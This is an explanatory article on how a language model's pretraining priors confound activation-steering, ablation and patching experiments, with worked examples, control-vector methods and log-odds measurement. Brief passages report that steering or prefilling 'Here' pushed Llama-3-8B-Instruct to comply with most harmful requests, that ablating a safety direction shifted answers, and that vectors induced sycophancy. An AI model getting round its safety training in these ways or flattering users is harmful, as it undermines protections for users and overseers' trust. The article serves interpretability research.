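# Pretraining Priors as Confounds in Steering and Activation-Intervention Experiments on Language Models

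## What steering is, and how a model's own tendencies can mislead

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing its internal state while it runs. A researcher pushes that state along a chosen direction and treats the change in the output as evidence of what the direction does. This inference is often sound, but some of the text a model produces after a push is what its training made likely, regardless of the direction. An experimenter who overlooks this can mistake such text for an effect of the direction, or miss a real effect.

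### The model before anyone touches it

A language model takes a stretch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on a very large text collection, adjusting it until the token that came next in the text tends to get a high probability. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both question-and-answer pairs and lists of questions.

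Developers make a chatbot by training the base model further on curated conversations and human ratings of its replies, among other things. The result is called a post-trained model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as able to play many characters and post-training as teaching it to play one, the helpful AI Assistant. The paper's experiments suggest that post-training ties a model to that character only loosely.

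Each token position in the model has a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities. So anything a researcher adds to the vector at a middle layer is passed on to all later layers.

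### Adding a vector

Steering is one line of arithmetic:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the model runs as usual, and a negative α pushes h in the direction opposite to v.

The vector v usually comes from comparing prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, an early and much-copied demonstration, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted the second recording from the first. Most of what the two prompts share cancels out, which leaves something like constant talk of weddings. They then added a multiple of that vector while the model continued the words "I went up to my friend and said". Without steering, the speaker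 apologized and refused to help the friend. With steering, the text turned to an episode of something called Wedding Season. A simpler vector, "weddings" minus a blank space, put wedding words into more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without steering.

A single pair of prompts carries accidents of wording, so researchers now mostly average. They collect one set of prompts that show the property and another set that don't, average the activations within each set, and take the difference of the two averages:

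v = μ₊ − μ₋

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse this version, which they trace to work by Rimsky and colleagues in 2024.

The added vector can be very large. Turner and colleagues built a vector from "Anger" minus "Calm" that worked at a strength of 10, where it was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream. By their rough estimate, about 90% of the input to the next layers came from the vector and the rest from the prompt. At a strength of 100, the wedding vector produced broken sentences that were still about weddings.

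*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a difference of averages at every token position of layer 40 and compares the output with a run at α = 0, where nothing is added. The model always chooses its most probable token, so any change in the output must come from adding this vector. The comparison cannot show whether the vector's direction caused the change.

Ablation and activation patching, two methods related to steering, raise the same question. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with a neutral value. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different input.

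### The prior as a confound

A confound is something that varies along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result by itself. For example, people who carry lighters get more lung cancer because more of them smoke.

Steering researchers often use "confound" to mean a flaw in the steering vector v. For instance, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies the word to a stray topic or writing style that gets into v along with the intended concept, and offers a method for filtering it out. The pretraining prior is a different confound. It consists of the continuations to which the model assigns high probability before any intervention, because of its training on large text collections. Since this confound is in the model, cleaning up v does not remove it.

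The prior can affect a model's output even without steering. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, asked Meta's open model Llama 3 to count rows of identical letters. It did well when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and scored 0% on most other lengths. Given a simple cipher, it decoded the letters of "infidel" correctly one at a time and then wrote "infield", a likelier string. These errors occurred in an unsteered model, so they show that the prior can override a correct computation, but not how often it does so in steered models.

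### Four things a model falls back on

A model's crudest default is to favour frequent tokens. Some entries in its activation vectors make words that are common in text overall more likely. When *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) set these entries to zero in Pythia-12B, an open research model, common tokens came out less often and rare ones more often. A similar tendency appears when models fail to recall a fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a baseline that was averaged over many contexts and correlated with token frequency favoured the wrong answer in 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures. Neither model was being steered towards a concept, so the tendency exists before any steering vector is added.

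Stronger steering can make a model repeat itself. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example "contentment contentment", which would look like a success if researchers were counting emotion words. It can also pass a fluency check, because many such checks reward predictable text and a repeated word is easy to predict. Stock document text can mislead in a similar way. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), the model Huginn-3.5B responds to a request for a fake scam identity with what looks like a Reddit moderator's notice. With random noise added to the model's internals, one run still produced the notice, while others produced a proper refusal. If the researchers had added a "refusal vector" instead of noise, those refusals would have looked like evidence that the vector worked.

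A model also has default answers, which it tends to give to particular questions when it has no better information. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when told to "Pick a random word". Defaults also vary between models, and Llama 3.1 405B hardly ever answers "apple" to the same prompts. Yes-or-no questions have defaults too. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that several models answered "Yes" at different rates to questions with no correct answer.

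These answers also come partly from post-training. In the same experiments, later stages of post-training made one model, Olmo3.1-32B, answer "No" more often to questions with no clear answer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces models' statements about their own consciousness through both pretraining and post-training data, and treats the trained answer as a disposition of the assistant character. An intervention that disturbs this character may therefore change the answer without affecting anything specific to consciousness.

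In that case, the model often returns to the fourth default, ordinary human-sounding text. When asked its name, Qwen 3 32B had been answering that it was Qwen, a language model. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from its Assistant character, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The prompt had told it to act as a debugger, which accounts for the profession but hardly for the name. Google's Gemma 2 27B mostly took on nonhuman identities under the same treatment, so not every model returns to human text.

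This default makes experiments on machine consciousness hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and manipulated features linked to deception and role-play. The model affirmed being conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and 16% when they amplified them. They argue that this is more than a loosening of assistant training, because the same intervention did not unlock other discouraged content, such as violent text, and had no effect after control prompts. This counts against a general loosening, but they also concede that the model may be imitating human self-description from its training data, and that tests on base models are needed to settle the question.

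In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), adding a "consciousness" vector moved models' survey answers closer to those of humans, and so did ablating a safety direction. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested the consciousness direction and found that it raised claims to hold a passport or a driver's licence almost exactly as much as claims to have feelings. The paper attributes this to a flaw in the vector, which mixes affirming consciousness with affirming anything about oneself. The result would also fit a return to the patterns of human text, since the people who wrote the training data had feelings and many of them had passports.

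### Two opposite errors

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher asks a model to name an animal and tests a "dog" vector and an "otter" vector. For comparison, the researcher also adds random vectors of the same length.

| Probability of the answer | No steering | Random vectors | The animal's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 40% | 70% | 75% |
| "otter" | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2% |

The dog vector produces a gain of 35 percentage points, but 30 of them appear under any push of that size because "dog" is the model's default answer. Those 30 points are the nonspecific effect. The other 5 depend on the vector's direction and are the specific effect. Without the middle column, the dog vector would look much stronger than the otter vector, even though its specific effect is smaller.

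The otter vector has the opposite problem. Comparable disturbances nearly eliminate the answer "otter", and the vector makes its odds about 200 times higher than they are under those disturbances. The otter vector's specific effect is 5.3 in log-odds, compared with 0.25 for the dog vector, where log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of giving the answer divided by the probability of not giving it. Yet someone reading the replies would see "otter" in only one of every fifty and could easily give up on the vector.

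Both errors can occur in real experiments. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested a vector meant to carry a particular task. In a Llama model, the vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, while comparison vectors of equal length reached at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task vector scored 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Without the comparison vectors, the Qwen result would have looked like successful steering.

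Ablation can mislead in the same way. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) removed a language direction from the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, and the share of Chinese characters in its output fell from 0.89 to 0.18. Srivastav interprets this drop as a fallback to English rather than as evidence that the model needs the direction to write Chinese. Adding the direction gave a much clearer result. At one setting, it raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.99, compared with only 0.03 for a random vector of equal length.

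A model's own tendencies can also hide a steering effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered models towards sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). Random and shuffled vectors lowered the sycophancy score in 8 of 10 tests, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. If disturbing the model lowers the score regardless of direction, a comparison with the unsteered model understates the real vector's effect. An effect can also be hidden when a model's default score is already at the end of the scale. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, the models' belief in spiritual claims started at the bottom, so subtracting the consciousness vector could not lower it.

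This confound doesn't make steering effects suspect in general. Across 109 steering settings in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the real vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while three kinds of control vector had effects near zero. The size of the confound varies with the model, the question and the steering strength, so researchers have to check for it in each experiment.

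The experimenter first measures how far the output has drifted towards generic text and how much it has changed beyond that drift. Those measurements let the experimenter choose a steering strength that moves the model off its default answer without making the text incoherent. Controls come next, because a control vector is informative only if it disturbs the model about as much as the steering vector does at the chosen strength. The experimenter can then interpret the result, knowing how much of the change a comparable push in another direction would have produced.

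## Why a disturbed model falls back on generic text

Pushing a model in an arbitrary direction often produces common words, loops or stock phrases rather than arbitrary output. This is partly because steering multiplies the probabilities that the model already had, so the prior remains in the result. A disturbance can also weaken the evidence from the prompt, which leaves more room for built-in tendencies such as a preference for common tokens. Researchers have worked out the arithmetic of the first effect for steered models, but most of what they know about the built-in tendencies comes from unsteered models.

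### The prior stays in as a factor

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse steering in a simplified model without layers. The model stores one vector h for each context, and a matrix turns h into a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The analysis assumes perfect training, meaning the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

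Under these assumptions, the logit of a token z in a context c is log p(z | c), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. The steering vector v is again the difference of averages μ₊ − μ₋, and the matrix acts on each part of a sum separately. Adding αv to h therefore changes the logit of z by αM(z), where

M(z) = average of log p(z | prompt) with the concept − average of log p(z | prompt) without it

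Exponentiating turns the sum log p + αM into a product:

steered p(z | c) ∝ p(z | c) × exp(αM(z))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each token's value by the total over all tokens gives its probability. The paper calls M(z) the token's log-odds. M(z) compares how likely the token is under the two sets of prompts, whereas the log-odds in the dog and otter example compared giving an answer with not giving it.

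Suppose "wedding" has a prior probability of 0.05 and M = 1, and all other tokens together have 0.95 and M = 0. At α = 2, the weight of "wedding" is 0.05 × e², or about 0.37, and its probability is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.95), or about 0.28. At α = 4, its probability is about 0.74. If we replace "wedding" with "nuptials", a rarer word with a prior of 0.0005 and the same M, the probability is only about 0.004 at α = 2 and 0.027 at α = 4.

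Steering multiplied the odds of both words by the same factor, about 7 at α = 2 and 55 at α = 4. Only their priors differed, so someone counting words in the output would wrongly conclude that the vector works well for "wedding" and hardly at all for "nuptials".

The formula explains why tokens that are likely in context keep their lead, but not why a disturbed model would drift towards tokens that are common in text overall. Its prior is the probability of a token in this particular context, and under the formula, steering never raises a token merely because it is common. A vector with M = 0 for every token would leave the output unchanged.

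### Tokens that rise and then fall

The same model has a less obvious consequence, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a bump. As α increases, the probability of a token changes at the rate

steered p(z | c) × (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current steered probability. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. But steering keeps shifting probability to tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising, and in time it overtakes every token except those with the highest M of all. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then fall. Tokens outside the concept reach their peak at a lower α than tokens belonging to it, and often at a negative α, in which case positive steering lowers them from the start.

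Adding a third entry to the wedding example makes the bump visible. Let "bridal" have a prior of only 0.001 but M = 2:

| Steering strength α | "wedding" (M = 1) | "bridal" (M = 2) | All other tokens (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 27% | 4% | 69% |
| 4 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| 6 | 11% | 88.5% | 0.5% |

Between α = 4 and α = 6, the word "wedding" becomes less frequent because the vector moves probability to a word that is even more typical of the concept. A researcher who counted only "wedding" might mistake this decline for a return to generic text. A falling count at high strength is therefore weak evidence of a fallback unless the researcher also checks which tokens replaced the counted word.

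As α grows without limit, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M and divides it among them in proportion to their priors. If two tokens with priors of 4% and 1% tie for the highest M, they end up with probabilities of 80% and 20%.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for the bump in eleven real models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering them towards twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. Most of the tokens they tracked rose and fell in probability as predicted. The tokens that eventually dominated had extreme values of M at the last layer but generally not at middle layers, so the formula only roughly describes steering at the middle layers of a real model.

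### When the vector drowns out the prompt

Real transformers behave differently at very high strengths because they normalize. Before each computation, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. As a result, each layer after the intervention can add only a limited amount to the stream, however large α is. A large enough αv dwarfs both the part that came from the prompt and everything the later layers add. The final normalization then shrinks the sum back to standard size, and practically only the direction of v is left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach

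LN(v) Wᵀ

where LN is the normalization and W is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits.

At this point the output no longer depends on the prompt. Text that ignores the prompt can also mean that the model has fallen back on its prior, but in this limit the text comes from the vector, since v appears in the expression and p(z | c) does not. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models use a normalization for which LN(−v) = −LN(v), so the tokens that rank highest when α is very large and positive rank lowest when it is very large and negative. A pull towards common words would favour the same tokens in both cases.

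The experimental results are consistent with the proof. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for the joy vector and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for the medical one. The models' prediction error on ordinary web text also stopped growing at high strengths, as expected once the output stops depending on the input. The results for a few concepts are ambiguous, however. The apathy vector produced "okay", "yeah" and "probably", and the sycophancy vector produced "you", all words that a generic fallback might also produce. When the researchers steered early layers, the dominant tokens were less related to the concept.

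In some models, part of the prior could remain even at this limit. Pythia models add a learned constant after the final normalization, which contributes equally to the logits whatever the vector. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* found that 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in Pythia-12B's constant coincide with dimensions that mostly favour frequent tokens. A heavily steered Pythia model might therefore keep some preference for frequent tokens, although the paper did not test this with steering.

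A fallback is more likely to matter at moderate steering strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found ranges of α in which a hyphen or a full stop became the most probable token and the text degenerated, before the concept dominated the output at higher strengths. In these ranges, the prompt, the vector and the later layers all contribute to the output, and neither the formula nor the limit describes the result.

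### Activations that no prompt produces

One reason to expect trouble at these strengths is that the later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length accepts only a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces one vector at a given layer and position. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space. With probability 1 over the model's random initial weights, adding a steering vector to one of them gives a vector that matches none of the others. Even if someone builds a steering vector to match another prompt's activation exactly, the two runs differ again at the next token.

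The proof concerns only exact matches, so an activation that misses a natural one by a billionth counts as unreachable, even if the model's output is the same. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close an activation comes to a natural one to future work. Their result also holds for random vectors, so it can't be used to tell a specific effect from a nonspecific one. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, although they got similar experimental results with a model whose numbers they had rounded to four bits.

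Their experiments suggest that ordinary steering doesn't erase the prompt, even when it completely changes the reply. In three small chat models, they searched token by token for the prompt whose unsteered activations came closest to the steered ones. They usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and at high steering strengths they still found something close to it. When they ran the recovered prompts without steering, the models gave their normal replies.

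The proof also does not imply that only steering can produce a given behaviour. When Mishra and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct begin its replies with the word "Here", the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 4% to 93%. Steering raised it to 99%, so the two methods produced similar behaviour even though the internal states must have differed.

The fallback depends on how far the steered activations are from natural ones, and on what a network does with very unfamiliar input. The best evidence on the second point comes from classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave image and text classifiers inputs increasingly unlike their training data, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions moved towards a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a typical classifier,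 that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data.

Kang and colleagues trace this to the weight matrices, which respond mainly to directions that were common in training. An unfamiliar input has less of its length along those directions, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and learned constants increasingly determine the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the constants alone produced an output very close to the blind guess.

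A language model is also a classifier, with tokens as its labels, so its best guess without any information from the input would be the token-frequency distribution. A steered model need not drift towards common tokens, however, because steering adds a signal rather than removing one, and later layers may respond strongly to it. The case for such drift is strongest when later layers barely respond to the added vector, because adding it weakens the prompt's signal after normalization. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the fallback, including adversarial inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses when networks fall back to a default and when their predictions become extreme. It lists normalization and the softmax among the reasons for falling back, and considers a plausible default more dangerous in some respects than an extreme prediction because it arouses less suspicion.

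### The head start of common tokens

Research has found parts of language models that could produce such a drift. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examined Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, which makes it possible to count how often each token occurs in it. The paper found that the higher the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning the more evenly the model spread probability over many tokens, the closer those predictions tended to be to the token-frequency distribution.

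Stolfo and colleagues then searched for the neurons involved, where a neuron is a single entry in the hidden layer of one of the model's processing blocks. For each neuron in the last layer, they replaced its activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They repeated this while holding fixed the part of the logits that rises and falls with the logarithm of token frequency. If much of the change disappeared, the neuron had been acting through token frequency. Ablating these token-frequency neurons also substantially changed the distance between the model's predictions and the token-frequency distribution. They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B as well.

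When one of the neurons is more active, the model becomes less confident and its predictions move closer to the token-frequency distribution. The neuron does this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, because on average the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur. A steered model could therefore move closer to the token-frequency distribution while using fewer common words, so researchers should not treat a shift toward that distribution as the same thing as using more common words.

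The later paper *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* found a more direct source of common words, activation entries that favour frequent tokens. These entries take extreme values for at least half of all inputs, and the last layer of Pythia-12B has 36 of them among its 5,120. They add about 5 to the logit of "the", multiplying its odds by nearly 150, even in contexts where the model predicts a different word, such as "States". The model predicts "States" only because the other 5,084 entries outweigh this addition. When the researchers set those other entries to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" in 15,272 of 50,000 contexts. Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8B often predicted "in", a comma or an opening parenthesis.

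This suggests how steering could produce common words even when the vector doesn't point towards them. If a disturbance scrambles the entries that carry information about the context, the constant head start has more influence on the next token. That would also explain the hyphens and full stops at moderate strengths. At extreme strengths the vector overwhelms the head start too, unless the model adds a constant after the final normalization. This explanation is an inference, because neither study steered a model towards a concept. It also can't apply to every model, since only five of the eight models in the later study had these frequency-favouring entries, and Gemma-9B was among the exceptions.

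Rare words may be at a further disadvantage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Niu and colleagues that models are worse at copying rare tokens from earlier in the text, even though copying should not depend on how common a token is. If that weakness carries over to steered models, a disturbance could make them lose a prompt's unusual words before its ordinary ones.

### From invented facts to repetition

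Common tokens are only one kind of generic text. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models write when they run out of knowledge in *From Loops to Oops*. They gave models 95 prompts that each asked for more items than exist, such as a list of the 25 colours in the Olympic rings. The models always generated their most probable token, and the researchers labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated.

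Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented plausible items. Longer training had a similar effect on Pythia-6.9B, which mainly repeated items after 2 to 4 billion tokens and invented more as training went on. Post-training usually shifted models further towards invention. Larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items (down from 16.4 to 9.7 per list) and invented more (up from 2.9 to 6.2) when the prompt gave no number, so the pattern did not depend on asking for too many items.

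The same order appeared within single outputs, which tended to start with correct items, go on to invented ones and end in repetition. Between inventing items and repeating text exactly, models often restated earlier facts in slightly different words. Sampling tokens more randomly reduced the repetition but increased the number of invented items.

If steering makes a model uncertain in a similar way, a small base model should tend to loop and a large post-trained model should tend to write fluent but made-up text. Made-up text is harder to recognize as a fallback than a loop, because an invented identity such as the software developer Alex Carter could pass for an effect of the vector. But Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty by asking models about things they didn't know, and steering may disturb a model in ways unrelated to missing knowledge.

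Experiments with steered models only partly fit this pattern. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, models with about a billion parameters got stuck repeating emotion words, while the larger Gemma-2-2B stayed coherent. Under strong steering, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 instead produced incoherent and extremely improbable text, and Qwen2.5 began inserting Chinese tokens. So a disturbed model doesn't always fall back on likely text, and an experimenter can't assume that all output the steering vector doesn't account for will look generic.

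Steering does not cause all the degenerate text seen in steering experiments. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports on long generated narratives that were meant to follow a course of wind strengths on the Beaufort scale. A judge model classified 65% of passages as degenerate under steering at a fixed strength and 50% as degenerate without steering, so most of the degeneration came with long generation itself. However, the model broke out of the story into assistant behaviour, such as giving a suicide hotline number, almost only when the researchers steered it, which looks like a return to post-training defaults.

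### How generated text feeds back on itself

Long outputs degenerate partly because the model conditions on its own output, so the prior p(z | c) changes as the text grows. In the wedding example, "wedding" started with a prior of 0.05, and steering at α = 2 raised it to 0.28. If the word then appears in the text and this raises its prior to 0.20, the same vector at the same strength gives it a probability of 0.65. The vector contributes as much as before, so the increase from 0.28 to 0.65 comes from the word's earlier appearance.

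Attention heads called induction heads can strengthen this loop. They match the current token to an earlier occurrence and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, and its predictions became much more confident during the copy. The model also has neurons that counteract this rise in confidence. When the researchers stopped one of them from rising above its average level, the entropy of the predictions during the copy fell by up to 70%. An intervention that disturbed such a neuron could therefore encourage loops, whatever concept it was meant to introduce, though Stolfo and colleagues did not test this with steering.

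Steering also reinforces the loop from outside, because researchers usually add the vector at every token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how the activations can drift away from natural ones as the steering strength grows or the additions accumulate, and how the text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive. It also cites Louapre's earlier explanation that steering suppresses the most likely continuations and the model then falls back on sequences it has already written.

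The layer also matters. When Srivastav steered three models from English to Chinese, strong interventions in later layers produced the most repetition, though details varied by model. Qwen 3.5-2B could repeat itself heavily while still writing in Chinese, so the vector's specific effect and the degeneration occurred together.

Steering strength alone doesn't determine how much a model repeats itself. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the variety of words in steered text relative to unsteered text. Suppressing a feature in a Qwen model at a coefficient of −500 left the variety at 94% of the unsteered level, while amplifying at +500 cut it to 46%. A steered Llama model used more varied words than it did without steering. Two interventions of the same strength can thus disturb a model by very different amounts, which makes it harder to choose a fair comparison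 vector.

Text can remain degenerate after steering stops. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, the researchers let the model continue from earlier passages with no intervention. The judge classified 82% of the continuations as clean when the context was clean, but only 28% when the context was fully degenerate. A brief disturbance early in an output can therefore affect everything after it, and the number of bad passages in a long text overstates how much the vector disturbed the model at any one step. Measuring the probabilities of the first token after the prompt avoids this problem, because the context does not yet contain any text generated under steering.

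## Measuring the drift toward generic text and the effect that remains

To separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of any comparable push, an experimenter needs three sets of outputs for the same prompts: one without steering, one with the real vector, and one with control vectors that push the model about as hard in other directions. The calculation takes two subtractions, and the harder part is deciding what to measure and which outputs to count.

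### Total, nonspecific and specific effects

Suppose the experimenter measures how often the model gives a certain answer. Then

total effect = result with the real vector − result without steering

nonspecific effect = average result with control vectors − result without steering

specific effect = total effect − nonspecific effect

The unsteered result cancels out of the last line, leaving the result with the real vector minus the average result with the controls.

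The specific effect can be zero or negative even when the total effect is large. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether steering could serve as a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as machine-written. A classifier had to distinguish steered from unsteered text after a program paraphrased it. With a random vector, the classifier scored 0.86 for a Llama model and 0.97 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a formality vector of the same strength, it scored only 0.70 and 0.90. Of the three meaningful vectors, only the sentiment vector produced a higher score than the random one, and only in the Llama model.

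Subtraction also assumes that the disturbance and the direction act independently, which they may not. Suppose a model normally refuses to answer a question, and a push of a certain strength in any direction breaks the refusal in half of the trials. In those trials, the model answers "otter" 40% of the time with the otter vector and 2% of the time with a control, so the overall rates are 20% and 1%, and the specific effect is 19 percentage points. If the same push breaks a second model's refusal in only a tenth of the trials, the overall rates are 4% and 0.2%, and the specific effect is only 3.8 points, even though the otter vector influences the choice of animal just as much.

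The two effects multiply in this case, so it is more informative to report separately how often the model answers and what it answers when it does. The second figure can mislead, because the trials in which the model answers may be unusual.

### Why log-odds are safer than percentage points

Even when the effects don't interact in this way, percentage points can mislead, because the same steering effect changes a probability by very different amounts depending on its starting value. Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), largely remove this problem. The table shows how a shift of 2 in log-odds changes different starting probabilities.

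| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

In the simplified model of steering, the same distortion made one vector seem to work well for "wedding" and hardly at all for "nuptials", although the vector multiplied the odds of both words by the same factor.

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this scale for questions with two possible answers. They subtract the logit of one answer from the logit of the other, repeat this at several steering strengths, and take the slope of the best-fitting line as the vector's effect. They then added a second vector that changed a stylistic trait, such as formality, and measured the slope again. On average, the slope kept 86% to 89% of its original value, so the second vector interfered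 only a little with the first. The one clear exception was adding formality in Qwen3-8B, where the model's preference between the two answers survived in only 61% of cases, compared with 93% overall.

Averaging probabilities across different prompts before converting to log-odds can also hide an effect. If half of the prompts start at 1% and half at 99%, the average probability is 50%. A log-odds shift of 2 on every prompt raises that average only to 53%, which looks like a shift of 0.14. Calculating the shift for each prompt and then averaging the shifts avoids this problem.

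Log-odds are also unreliable when counts are small. With no hits in 100 trials, they are minus infinity. A common remedy is to add half a hit and half a miss, which gives −5.3 for no hits and −4.2 for one hit, so a single chance hit still moves the result by 1.1. Reading the answer's probability directly from the model avoids this. A large change in log-odds may have no practical importance. Going from 0.001% to 0.01% is a shift of 2.3, but no user would notice it, so it helps to report the raw probabilities as well.

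### Subtracting what all vectors share

These calculations require the experimenter to know in advance which answer to look for. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured thousands of possible changes at once. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as weddings or the last digit of a year. The method, SAE-Targeted Steering, works as follows:

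1. Steer the base model Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and let it write many short texts from a neutral opening. To study single features, the researchers generated 896 texts of 32 tokens for each one.
2. Pass the texts back through the model and the SAE, and average the activation of each of the SAE's 16,384 features over all texts and positions.
3. Do the same with unsteered texts and subtract. The result, y, is a list of 16,384 total effects.
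4. Repeat this for 50,000 steering vectors from a larger SAE, scaling each vector so that it raises the model's prediction error by the same amount.
5. Fit the equation y = xM + b to the results, where x is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, M is a matrix and b is a list of numbers that is the same for every vector.

The third step alone gave some surprising results. One feature is active on the names of months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its vector made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next in such dates. But the largest change, 4.58, was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. The next largest, 1.38, was in a feature that represents the number two. Chalnev and colleagues chose this example because it was odd, and common features do not always change the most. For a wedding vector, the two largest changes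 were in wedding features, and a common feature came third.

The list b is the part of the prediction that all vectors share. For two exactly opposite vectors, the xM terms cancel, so their predicted effects average to b. So b estimates the effect of steering at this strength regardless of direction, which is close to the nonspecific effect. No steering would produce no change, but b can differ from zero because the data contain no examples of weak steering.

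However, b reflects more than the pretraining prior. Its two largest entries, −0.97 and 0.85, belong to features that respond strongly to the marker at the start of a text, and another large entry belongs to a feature that is active at every position after the second. These features have more to do with a token's place in the text than with what the model finds likely. A feature for repeated patterns has an entry of −0.41, so the fit doesn't suggest that steering generally made these short texts repetitive. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that b may also reflect features of incoherent text, which would be unsurprising since they scaled every vector to do the same amount of damage. All 50,000 vectors came from an SAE, so random directions might have a different shared effect.

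The common feature that changed by 4.58 in response to the month vector has an entry of only 0.34 in b. If these figures are on the same scale, most of the change was specific to that vector, even though the feature has no obvious connection with months. A change in a very common feature may therefore be specific to the vector that caused it.

To steer towards a feature j, the method builds a new vector s:

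s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

Here M_j is the column of M for feature j, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The first term is the direction the fit predicts will raise feature j the most. The second is the direction predicted to move the features most strongly along b, because the effect of x along b is (xM)·b, which equals x·(Mb). The researchers then rescale s to length 1. The shared change b still occurs, and the second term pushes the other way to compensate for it rather than subtracting the nonspecific effect from a result.

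The method improved steering. A language model rated each text for topic and coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. Averaged over nine topics at the best strength for each, the new vectors scored 0.36, compared with 0.22 for differences of averages and 0.13 for the SAE's own vectors. Coherence at first rose above the unsteered level of 0.64. To find out why, Chalnev and colleagues steered with only the second term, which was meant to remove a shared effect. Coherence climbed to 0.72 before falling, while random vectors produced no such rise. But at high strength, steering with this term also put a proper noun into almost every text, and the researchers suspect that the judge may have rewarded proper nouns.

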